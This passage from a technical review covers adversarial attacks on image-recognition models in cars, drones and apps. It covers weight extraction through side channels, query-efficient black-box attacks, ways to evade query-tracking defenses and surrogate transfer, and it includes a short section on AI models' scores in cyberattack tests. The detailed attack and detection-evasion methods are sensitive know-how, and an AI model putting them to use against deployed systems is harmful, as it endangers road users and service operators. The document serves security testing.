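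None of the five schemes protected the model nearly as well as full shielding. For ResNet18, a common classifier, on a dataset of ten everyday categories, the stolen copy was 95.9% accurate with no shielding and 19.9% accurate with the whole model shielded. Under the five schemes, it was between 87.6% and 93.9% accurate. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the copies made under the schemes were 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as those made under full shielding, compared with 4.28 times for no shielding. The scrambling scheme did worst because the attacker could undo 95% of the scrambling by comparing the weights with the public model.

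Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which developers work. A developer usually takes a public model, trains all of it on private data and only then decides what to hide. By that time, private information has spread through every layer, and the attacker can use the public model as a good first guess at whatever is hidden. Shielding more layers helps, but by an unpredictable amount. When the researchers shielded AlexNet, an older classifier, starting from the output end, they could match full protection with 39% of the computation inside the trusted environment on two datasets, but needed 100% on the other two.

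Their own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. It leaves the public model's weights unchanged, trains small private additions to it, and shields those additions along with the public model's non-linear operations. Copies stolen from it were 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen under full shielding, and the trusted environment did less than a tenth of the computation that the other schemes needed for similar security.

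The experiments used classifiers that return only a label, and a driving system's detector may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the trusted environment leaks nothing. TEESlice builds on a public model, which an attacker who wants adversarial examples can use as the basis for a surrogate. This advantage, which their accuracy figures don't capture, means the attacker is still gray-box.

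### Reading weights from electromagnetic signals

Even a chip whose weights software cannot read gives off faint electromagnetic signals as its circuits switch. A side-channel attack uses such physical traces. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used one to recover weights from the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, two small Nvidia computers that developers build into cameras and robots.

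The attack works because a chip can't compute a large sum all at once. A convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. In its simplest form, the chip keeps a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous total can calculate the new total for every possible value of wⱼ and count how many bits change when it overwrites the old one. The signal tends to grow with the number of changed bits, so over many runs with different inputs, the counts for the correct value will match the recorded signal best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has 35,330 possible values, few enough to try them all.

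| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers reached | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect and align recordings | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Further computation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters. Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take more than 11 years on one machine, though the work is easy to divide among many. From the second layer on, the Orin Nano's chip adds four products at a time, so the attacker must test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract a whole model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

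Horvath and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, has an identical board to practice on, and can open the target and feed it known inputs. They used a network with random weights rather than attacking a finished product. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a 2026 survey, concludes from the work that even closed commercial GPU software is vulnerable to this kind of attack. That is correct, but recovering only the first two layers doesn't give an attacker white-box access, because the gradient has to pass through all the other layers as well.

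Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. This advice is reasonable for a camera in a locked building, but a company that sells robots to the public can't follow it.

### One extraction, many units

Extracting a model can be worth a lot of effort if the attacker can use it against many targets. Sun and colleagues counted 347 apps that used the same models and the same protection as the 18 they had opened. One encrypted model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. An attacker could extract such a model from the least protected app and use it against the others. The same applies to cars that share a camera supplier.

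Per-device keys don't change this. Each car stores a different encrypted file, but all the files decrypt to the same weights. An attacker who extracts the weights from their own car therefore has the model that runs in every other car on that version. An adversarial patch reaches the model through the camera, so the attacker doesn't need the other cars' keys.

Such keys still prevent a thief from reading files copied out of someone else's car, and they stop one stolen key from unlocking the whole fleet's storage. They also let the maker recognize a compromised unit and refuse to send it new models. To make an extracted model useless against other cars, the maker would have to vary the weights themselves, as in Wu and colleagues' hypernetwork defense, which generates new detectors for every frame. A maker who shipped a separately trained model in each car would have to validate every one,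 and an adversarial patch might still transfer between models.

Model updates make a stolen copy outdated, but how much this hurts the attacker depends on how they got the copy. The Berlin team spent months tuning their glitch but wouldn't have to repeat that work. The glitch acts before any replaceable software runs, so a software update can't easily prevent it, and the team could probably extract each new version with little effort. An attacker who records electromagnetic signals has to collect millions of new recordings whenever the weights change. Frequent updates would therefore hinder this attacker more than the Berlin team, provided that adversarial patches made for the old model stop working on the new one.

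### From a model file to a working attack

Developers build models for phones and cars to run fast, and such models often can't compute gradients. Quantization, for instance, turns each weight into a small integer q, from which the software recovers an approximate value:

w ≈ s(q − z)

Here s is a scale and z an offset, both stored in the file. Recovering w is easy, but getting useful gradients is harder because the model also rounds numbers as it runs. A rounded number stays the same under most tiny changes to the image, so its gradient is almost always zero.

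With existing conversion tools, Zhou and colleagues could turn only 16 of their 244 phone models (6.6%) into a form that computes gradients. They then wrote a tool, REOM, that removes the rounding steps and replaces operations that ordinary training software doesn't support. REOM converted 92.6% of the models, and most of the converted models produced nearly the same outputs as the originals.

Earlier attacks on phone models had relied on surrogates. When Zhou and colleagues compared digital attacks, those using surrogates succeeded 10.23% of the time, while those on the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, with changes to the image a hundred times smaller. The size of the gap depends on how closely the surrogates resembled their targets, and Zhou and colleagues point out that close surrogates are often hard to find.

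Where conversion fails, the attacker can still run the copy in private and estimate the gradient from its answers.

The attacker also has to reproduce the preprocessing. A car's camera corrects the colors of each image, and the car's software crops and resizes the result before the model receives it. If the attacker's copy resizes images differently, the optimization may rely on fine detail in the patch that the real car blurs away. Extracted code can solve this, which is one reason the Berlin team's results matter even without the networks. One developer in the study by Sun and colleagues relied on this obstacle alone, encrypting the list of input features for a malware-detection model but leaving the model unencrypted. Sun and colleagues recovered the list from the running app.

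For a camera, the attacker can check whether the extracted copy matches the purchased unit by showing both the same scenes and comparing their outputs. Extraction does not solve the problems that distance, lighting and printing cause for the attack.

### Help from AI systems

Much of the work in these cases was understanding unfamiliar code and file formats, and AI systems have become good at some of this. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests them on self-contained cybersecurity tasks, including reverse engineering. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model has solved all of the basic tasks since at least February 2026. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, though newer models have since appeared.

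AISI also runs a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. The simulation is closer to stealing weights from a maker's servers than to opening a car's computer. AISI also cautions that its separate tasks cover only some of the skills that real attacks require. Neither result measures how much AI reduces the effort of extracting a perception model.

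AI systems are likely to save more labor on some of these attacks than on others. Attacking a phone app is entirely software work, and Sun and colleagues had to investigate the awkward cases by hand, so labor could fall most there. In the Tesla work, an AI system might have shortened the study of proprietary formats, but it could not have done the soldering, and the team spent months adjusting a physical circuit. An AI system might now speed up the analysis of Nvidia's compiled code that Horvath and colleagues had to do before they could start, but recording from the Jetson Nano would still take ten days. A tester who bases labor estimates on any of these studies should therefore reduce the hours for software analysis before reducing those for hardware work.

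## Attacks that use only the system's answers

An attacker who can't extract the weights, or doesn't want to spend months trying, can still show images to the product and observe its responses. Whether this is practical depends mostly on how many images the attack requires. The number ranges from a handful to several million, depending on what the product returns and how the attacker chooses each image.

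### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the product returns confidence scores, two queries give the slope of the loss in one direction. The obvious way to get the whole gradient is by finite differences. The attacker queries the product with one pixel value raised slightly, then with it lowered slightly, and repeats this for every value in the image. A common input size for classifiers, 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. A product that processes 30 frames a second would need about 2.8 hours to answer them, and an attack of 100 gradient steps would take more than 11 days.

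Using a sticker, which covers less of the image, doesn't reduce the number of queries much. A sticker 50 pixels square has only 7,500 values, so each gradient takes 15,000 queries. But the attacker also has to average over photographs taken from different distances and angles, and using 20 photographs brings the total back to 300,000 queries per gradient.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. The attacker draws n random patterns u₁, …, uₙ, adds each one to the image and subtracts it, and calculates

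g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × the sum over i of [L(f(x + d + σuᵢ), y) − L(f(x + d − σuᵢ), y)] uᵢ

Here σ is a small step size. Each pattern counts towards the estimate g in proportion to how much it raises the loss. Ilyas and colleagues used 25 patterns, or 50 queries, per estimate. Finite differences would need about 6,000 times as many queries for a 224×224 image.

Such an estimate is very noisy. With 25 random directions out of 150,528, the cosine of the angle between g and the true gradient is typically about √(25/150,528), or 0.013, so the two are almost at right angles. But g still has a small component in the true gradient's direction, and over many steps these components add up while the errors tend to cancel.

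Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, a classifier with 299-pixel inputs, for which one full finite-difference gradient would require 536,406 queries. Their attack took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% as many. It made the classifier give a chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images, changing no pixel value by more than 5% of its range. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores only for its top few labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in a picture of skiers, keeping "dog" on the list. The result looked like the skiers, but the service labeled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

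### Random search

Attackers with scores can also do without a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used trial and error:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each stripe's color values by the maximum allowed.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to plus or minus the maximum, with one sign for each color.
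3. Query the model. If the correct label's lead over its closest rival has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller squares until the label changes.

On a 224-pixel image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Each attempt uses one query. The attack fooled ResNet-50, a common classifier, on every image, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. On another classifier the median was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Any wrong label counted as a success, an easier task than the one Ilyas and colleagues set themselves. On equal terms, random search still needed far fewer queries than Bandits, a later gradient-estimating attack, averaging 197 on Inception v3 against 957 for Bandits.

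Random search can even beat a white-box attack when the model has gradient masking, meaning it looks robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried both on a handwritten-digit classifier with this problem. Projected gradient descent with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36%, while a single run of random search reduced it to 2.4%.

### Labels alone

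Boundary Attack, the first method for attackers who see only the model's predicted label, starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original image in small random steps. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first version of the attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

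HopSkipJump wastes fewer steps because it first works out which way the boundary faces:

1. Search along the line between the original picture and the misclassified image, halving the interval each time, to find a point on the boundary. Ten queries locate it to one part in a thousand.
2. Add n small random patterns r₁, …, rₙ to that point and query each result. Set zᵢ to +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right.
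3. Average the products zᵢrᵢ. The average points towards the wrong side of the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the model is wrong, and return to the first stage.

A third attack, RayS, tries only changes that move each pixel value either up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction of the change in large blocks of pixels, then in smaller ones, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance to the decision boundary.

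Except in the first row, the table gives median queries per image. The last three rows come from Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50. The final column assumes a bench setup that gets one label every five seconds, for instance from a dashboard icon.

| Attack | Needs | Queries | At 30 answers a second | At one label every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, one step | Scores | 301,056 | 2.8 hours | – |
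| Random directions, chosen wrong label | Scores | 11,550 | 6 minutes | – |
| Square Attack, any wrong label | Scores | 11 | Under a second | – |
| Random directions, chosen wrong label | Label | 2.7 million | 25 hours | 156 days |
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | Label | 4,555 | 2.5 minutes | 6 hours |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | Label | 3,591 | 2 minutes | 5 hours |
| RayS, any wrong label | Label | 328 | 11 seconds | 27 minutes |

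The figure of 2.7 million queries comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who estimated a score from labels by adding random noise to the image 50 times and measuring how stable the model's answer was. Their attack using only the top label and its score took a median of 49,624 queries, and 50 times that is close to 2.7 million.

These counts are rough, because they depend heavily on how small the change has to be. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, put HopSkipJump at 20,000 to 24,000 queries, several times the figure in the table. The table is also out of date. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, consider attackers who can make only a few queries, such as under 100. They build on RayS, but choose the starting pattern from the image's frequencies,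 which uses no queries, and then avoid breaking up the parts of that pattern that belong together. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, including on commercial services. A tester should therefore assume that a label-only attack on a digital classifier takes hundreds of queries, and perhaps fewer.

### A cloud account, a bench and the open road

The same attack can be easy or hopeless depending on where the attacker sends the queries.

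| | Metered cloud service | Purchased unit on a bench | Fielded system seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Every pixel | A screen or print in front of the camera, or the camera's data line | Objects placed in the scene |
| Answer | Often scores | Whatever the product displays or logs | Visible behavior, such as braking |
| Limit on queries | Price and the provider's rules | The attacker's time | Chances to meet the system |
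| Who might notice | The provider | Nobody | Operators and passers-by |

Price alone rarely stops an attack on a cloud service. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 one commercial image service charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the attack with 11,550 queries would cost about $22, and the one with 2.7 million would cost about $6,500. Rate limits and monitoring are bigger obstacles, though about a quarter of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues allowed outsiders at least 1,000 queries.

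Buying the product removes both obstacles, since the queries no longer pass through the provider. Debenedetti and colleagues say a natural target for label-only attacks is a self-driving system whose hardware protects the model. The buyer may get less detailed answers, however. The owner of the car with the sign recognizer sees only whether an icon appears, perhaps after the software has compared several frames, so 30 frames a second can yield only one label every few seconds. At that rate, RayS would still finish in half an hour and HopSkipJump in an afternoon, but the attack that rebuilds a score from labels would take five months.

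An attack through a real camera would probably take longer than these times. Label-only attacks depend on tiny differences near the boundary, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that many published attacks use steps far smaller than an ordinary image file can store. A camera filming a screen also adds noise, so the attacker would have to repeat many queries or accept a more visible change. But the bench's answers already reflect the product's real preprocessing, which an attacker with extracted weights has to reproduce.

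On the open road, each query is an attempted attack that somebody may see. If an attacker could show altered signs to passing cars of the right model 20 times a day, and could tell from outside how each car read them, RayS would take 16 days and HopSkipJump six months. Weather, speed and software version would also vary between queries. For a system the attacker can't buy, such as the military drone, queries are a realistic way to check a finished attack but a poor way to build one.

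### Counting the queries that raise suspicion

Some services react to what an image shows, even if the number of queries is normal. A site that filters out nudity ignores a thousand holiday pictures but may suspend an account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore calculate the attacker's cost as:

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

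A flagged query is one that the model assigns to the category the attacker wants to escape. In the attacks measured, at least half of the queries were flagged, including 84% in Boundary Attack.

Halving the interval each time finds the boundary in the fewest queries, but the system flags about half of them. An attacker can get fewer flags by using an idea from a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which an egg survives. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker who starts on the unflagged side and moves in small steps gets only one flag, but at a precision of one part in a thousand, this takes up to 1,000 queries instead of ten. An attacker who can accept two flags can take large steps first and then small ones, which takes about 63 queries.

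The method cut RayS's flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but required 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries overall. Debenedetti and colleagues then attacked a commercial nudity detector with 200 images. Their version needed a median of 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for ordinary RayS, though the changes to the images were visible. The method works badly for HopSkipJump, which spends most of its queries on random patterns near the boundary. It reduced HopSkipJump's flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and multiplied its unflagged queries by at least 350.

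Counting failed queries separately from the total matters when failures have consequences for the attacker. A bank that uses the face-matching service may lock an account after a few failed matches, so the number of failures limits the attack. An attacker testing a stop sign on a bench raises no suspicion however often they show it to the system, so only the total number of queries matters.

### Defenses that look for related queries

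A provider can also watch for long runs of nearly identical images, which all the methods above send and ordinary customers seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed recording past queries, comparing each new query with them, and closing any account whose queries are too similar. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers could get around this defense by spreading their queries over fewer than 25 accounts.

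Blacklight, a later defense, compares queries across all accounts and rejects those that resemble an earlier one. To save time, it reduces each image to a set of short codes and compares those. Its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for the record of past queries to reset each day would need about three years to complete an attack.

Feng and colleagues confirmed that six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. They then adapted the attacks to use the defense's rejections to work out how different each query had to be from earlier ones. For every combination of defense and dataset they tried, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the added queries would have cost $1 to $18 on commercial services. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the adapted random-direction attack succeeded every time with about 10,500 queries,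 but the adapted Boundary Attack succeeded only 38% of the time.

Defenders then developed better ways to compare queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting six adapted attacks within an average of three queries and reducing their success rate to zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links queries into sequences and analyzes the shape of each sequence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

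The newest defense, from Lee and colleagues, first looks for similar images and then checks whether the scores depend on one another over time, as they do when an attacker chooses each query based on the last answer. Adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack had no success against it within 50,000 queries. This result is weaker than it sounds, because Lee and colleagues used only 20 images per dataset and left out the adapted attacks that had worked best for Feng and colleagues. On one dataset of small images, their adapted attacks also failed completely against Blacklight, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% against it with the same two attacks. The settings may have differed, but when an attack fails against a defense already known to be weak, its failure against a new defense is little evidence that the new one is strong.

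A fast attack could also finish before a defender's check begins. Lee and colleagues' second check needs at least 15 similar queries, while Square Attack used a median of 11 on an undefended ResNet-50.

Video is harder still, because consecutive camera frames are nearly identical even without an attack. When Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 harmless sequences of camera stills, it flagged 96 in one setup and all 100 in another. When tuned to stop these false alarms, it caught only about half of the real attacks (41 and 53 out of 100). *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyzes this trade-off in general. Lee and colleagues' own method avoided the false alarms by assuming that scores from harmless frames vary independently. That assumption may suit a fixed security camera, but it looks doubtful for a car, where the score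 for a stop sign should rise steadily as the car approaches.

Query tracking therefore makes most sense for services that receive separate uploads, such as the face-matching service. So far, no published result justifies treating query tracking as a reason to leave query attacks out of a test plan.

### Compression and visible traces

An attack that succeeds during the queries may fail when the attacker uses the image elsewhere. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether finished adversarial examples survive JPEG compression and escape notice by software and people. They compared four attacks that use scores: Square Attack, their own method ECLIPSE, and two versions of SimBA, one that changes one pixel value at a time and one that changes one frequency at a time. They used 150 images per attack and tried to make a classifier label cats as dogs.

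| | Survived compression | Detector's score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | People saw little or no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA, pixels | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA, frequencies | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

The last column comes from a survey of 127 people, who judged images with half the permitted change. Square Attack is quick but leaves conspicuous blocks of color. ECLIPSE smooths its estimated gradients, which makes the pattern coarser and harder for the detector to recognize, but it needs a median of 8,125 queries.

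Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success in 89% of cases" after compression, counting every image that lost less than 0.3 of its confidence as a success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image that loses nearly 0.3 will often be classified as a cat again. The stricter figure of 18.7% is a better measure, and it means that compression spoiled most examples from every attack.

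This result applies to an attacker who builds the image on one system and uses it on another. If the attacker instead queries a service that compresses each upload before classifying it, or a complete car camera, the answers already reflect that processing, and the search will favor changes that survive it. The study also covers only digital images and one pair of animals, so its percentages don't apply to printed patches.

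### Copying the model from its answers

All these attacks start again for each new image. An attacker with many targets can instead collect or generate images, have the product label them, and train a surrogate model on the results. This is a form of model extraction that needs no access to the hardware. The attacker can then compute gradients on the surrogate without querying the product again. This suits stickers especially well, because the attacker can average over thousands of views.

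Ilyas and colleagues report that earlier researchers fooled commercial services run by Google, Amazon and MetaMind in this way. Those attacks were against models trained on small datasets, such as handwritten digits, and any wrong label counted as a success. Attacks that aim for a particular label carry over less reliably, especially to models trained on large datasets.

At one label every five seconds, a bench running around the clock could label about 17,000 images a day, or 100,000 in six days. Starting from a public base model would reduce the number needed, as with the warehouse robot. But too few answers produce an inaccurate copy, as Zhang and colleagues found when they shielded a whole classifier.

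Accuracy is not quite the right measure, though. A copy helps an attack if its gradient points roughly the same way as the target's. Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the copy's loss. If the copy has the right direction for a fraction a of the values, regardless of how steep each slope is, then to a first approximation:

rise in the target's loss = (2a − 1) × the rise with the real weights

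A copy of the model that gives the right direction of change for half the input values is useless, and one that is right for 60% gives a fifth of the white-box effect. That can be enough if the attacker is free to make larger changes, as with a sticker. Which values are right also matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attack can succeed over 70% of the time with the right direction for only the 20% to 30% of values that have the steepest gradients.

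Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary photographs and still have different gradients, since most photographs lie far from any decision boundary. The attacker can test whether the copy is useful for attacks by building a few adversarial examples on it and submitting them to the product, at one query each. A tester judging an extraction threat should do the same and record how many of the examples fool the product, because the copy's accuracy on ordinary images could overstate or understate the threat.

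A surrogate that is too weak to attack on its own can still reduce the number of queries an attack needs. ECLIPSE uses a surrogate trained separately on a similar task to choose which parts of the picture to alter first. Without it, the median number of queries rose from 8,125 to 9,880.

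## Attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who can query the product can soon find out whether a surrogate model works well enough. The enemy state hiding vehicles from the military drone and the vandal who never gets into the car can't check this. They build an adversarial example on their own model and put it in place without knowing whether it will work. Their chances depend on how closely that model resembles the target, so a maker's secrecy helps against them only if it keeps their model from resembling the target closely.

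### Why an attack on one model fools another

Any surrogate, including a copy trained on the product's answers, is useful if its gradient points partly in the same direction as the target's. A small step along the surrogate's gradient has cos θ times the effect of a white-box step of the same size, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This fraction doesn't have to be large. In an image with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of only 0.05 does roughly 20 times as much damage as random noise of the same size.

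Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, checked that the direction of an adversarial change is what makes it work. They built adversarial changes on a surrogate model, then shuffled each change among the pixels, which keeps its size but scrambles its direction. They tested both versions on a classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.86 on clean images, 0.44 on adversarial images and 0.85 on images with the shuffled changes.

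Two models' gradients point partly the same way because the models have learned the same task from similar images and rely on some of the same features. Each gradient also has a part that reflects the quirks of one model. An attacker wants to keep the shared part and lose the quirks, and averaging does that. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, work this out for gradients taken from K random crops of an image. If σ² is the variance of one crop's gradient and ρ is the average correlation between the crops' quirks, the variance of the average is at most

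σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

If the quirks of ten crops are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging over the crops leaves a tenth of the variance. If ρ is 0.2, 28% remains, and adding more crops cannot reduce it below 20%. The same arithmetic applies to averaging over an ensemble of surrogate models, so a few different models should help an attacker more than many near-copies of one model.

Attacks need to average gradients over several crops because some surrogates produce very different gradients for different crops of the same image. Zhao and colleagues used vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of small patches before processing it. Moving the image by a few pixels changes what falls into each patch, which changes the gradient. Even when two crops shared 60% of their area, the cosine similarity between their gradients stayed below 0.1.

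Optimizing an attack more closely to the surrogate can make it transfer less well to the target. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make one picture look like another to a set of surrogates. Optimizing the whole picture at every step produced the closest match on the surrogates but the worst results on the target models. Optimizing a different random crop at each step matched the surrogates less closely but transferred much better. Rotating or shifting the picture also helped, while changing only its colors did little.

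### What each secret was worth in RAND's experiment

In a 2022 RAND Corporation report for the US Department of Defense, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how an attacker's knowledge affects an attack's success. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object. The classifier had no defenses and was 73% accurate on clean images. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 images not used in training, giving the attacker five levels of knowledge. An attacker without the training data collected their own, and one who didn't know the architecture guessed it incorrectly.

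| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy, in points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

An attacker without the architecture, training data or weights did 85% of the damage of an attacker who had all three. Knowing the architecture alone added 3 points, knowing the training data alone added 2, and knowing both added 8. Each seems to help more when the attacker already has the other, although differences of a point or two could easily come from retraining the models with a different random seed. Obtaining the weights as well added only 2 more points.

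These figures are unsuitable for a car's test plan, partly because every attack in the table pushed the classifier's accuracy close to 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten labels. Results that are all near that rate can't differ by much. A weaker attack or a more robust target might have shown clearer differences between the five attackers.

The ignorant attacker's surrogate was also fairly similar to the target. RAND's Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that a model trained separately comes out much like the target. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera weakened the attack by only 2 points. The attacker's guess at the architecture was wrong, but seems to have been close. The main text gives the two networks 64 and 32 "hidden layers", but a note describes the target as a three-layer network, so the attacker probably had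 a narrower version of the same design. The attacker could also change every pixel, which isn't possible with a sticker.

The gap can be far larger, as it was for the phone-app models that Zhou and colleagues attacked.

RAND's team warns that results may vary from case to case and recommends that the Department of Defense repeat the study on its production models. It also advises the department to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data, though it concedes in a note that revealing such details gave its attacker only a minor advantage. The experiment doesn't really support singling out those two, since knowing the architecture helped the attacker slightly more than knowing the training data.

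The same paper also tested a way to recover from a leak. The defender divides the training data into three parts, trains a model on each, deploys one and keeps the others as replacements in case someone steals its weights. Each model is weaker because it learns from less data. Under attack by someone with no inside knowledge, these models kept 10% to 12% accuracy, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. A leak would have reduced the single model's accuracy to 8%. The defender therefore loses 6 to 8 points against outsiders and gains 2 to 4 points after a theft.

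### Whether the model has a defense

The RAND classifier had no defense, and a surrogate that works well against an undefended target may work poorly against a defended one. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers. Some classifiers were undefended, and others had published defenses, such as training to resist adversarial examples. They used 18 of the classifiers as surrogates and attacked the rest.

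Without any attack, the defended models misclassified 12.28% of CIFAR-10 images. VNI-FGSM, an elaborate variant of the fast gradient sign method, raised that error rate by only 3.40 percentage points when the attacker built it on undefended surrogates, but by 17.19 points when the attacker used a defended surrogate. The average increase across all nine attacks was 2.54 points with undefended surrogates and 9.00 with the defended one. On ImageNet, VNI-FGSM raised the error rate by 1.67 points with undefended surrogates and 8.07 with the defended one.

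A mismatch weakens the attack even more when the surrogate is defended and the target is not. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, VNI-FGSM produced an error rate of 85.55% with undefended surrogates and 29.82% with the defended one. The defended surrogate's level of robustness made little consistent difference, so an attacker can use more or less any defended model from a public collection.

Earlier evaluations had mostly used undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues compare the best attack from each type of surrogate and calculate that this practice understated the added error on defended CIFAR-10 models by a factor of up to 3.73. A maker who tests a defended model only against ordinary public surrogates also underestimates the error an attack can add.

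It would seem to follow that a maker should hide whether its model has a defense. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to work out how much that would gain. In their game, the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. These are the payoffs for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, in percent:

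| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Surrogate defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the defender has to announce its choice of model and the attacker then responds, as in a Stackelberg game. If the defender announces an undefended model, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate and the defender's loss is 58.16. If it announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the loss is 36.41. The defender therefore chooses the defended model.

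Now suppose that neither side sees the other's choice. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. No single cell of the table will do. If both sides choose "defended", the defender does better by switching to an undefended model (34.84). The attacker would then switch too (58.16), the defender would switch back (30.01), and so on in a circle. So both have to randomize. Let q be the probability that the defender deploys an undefended model. The defender chooses q so that both surrogates are equally good for the attacker:

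58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 6.40/29.72, or 21.5%, and substituting q into either side gives an error rate of 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time. Hiding the choice lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 points, from 36.41% to 36.07%.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for each attack on each dataset. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of the 18 games, by at most 1.04 points, and did not help in the other seven, including VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10. When they also let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, secrecy gained the defender 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. They present the results as a sign that transparency can be at odds with security, which is true, but the gains from secrecy are tiny.

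Even the 0.34-point gain is hard to achieve, because the defender must actually deploy an undefended model 21.5% of the time, and few makers of safety-critical products would want to explain that after an accident. The defender could publish this percentage and do just as well, as long as it hid which model each unit received, because the attacker in a Nash equilibrium already knows the odds. The transparent defender in Fenaux and colleagues' game does worse only because the rules don't let it announce a random choice.

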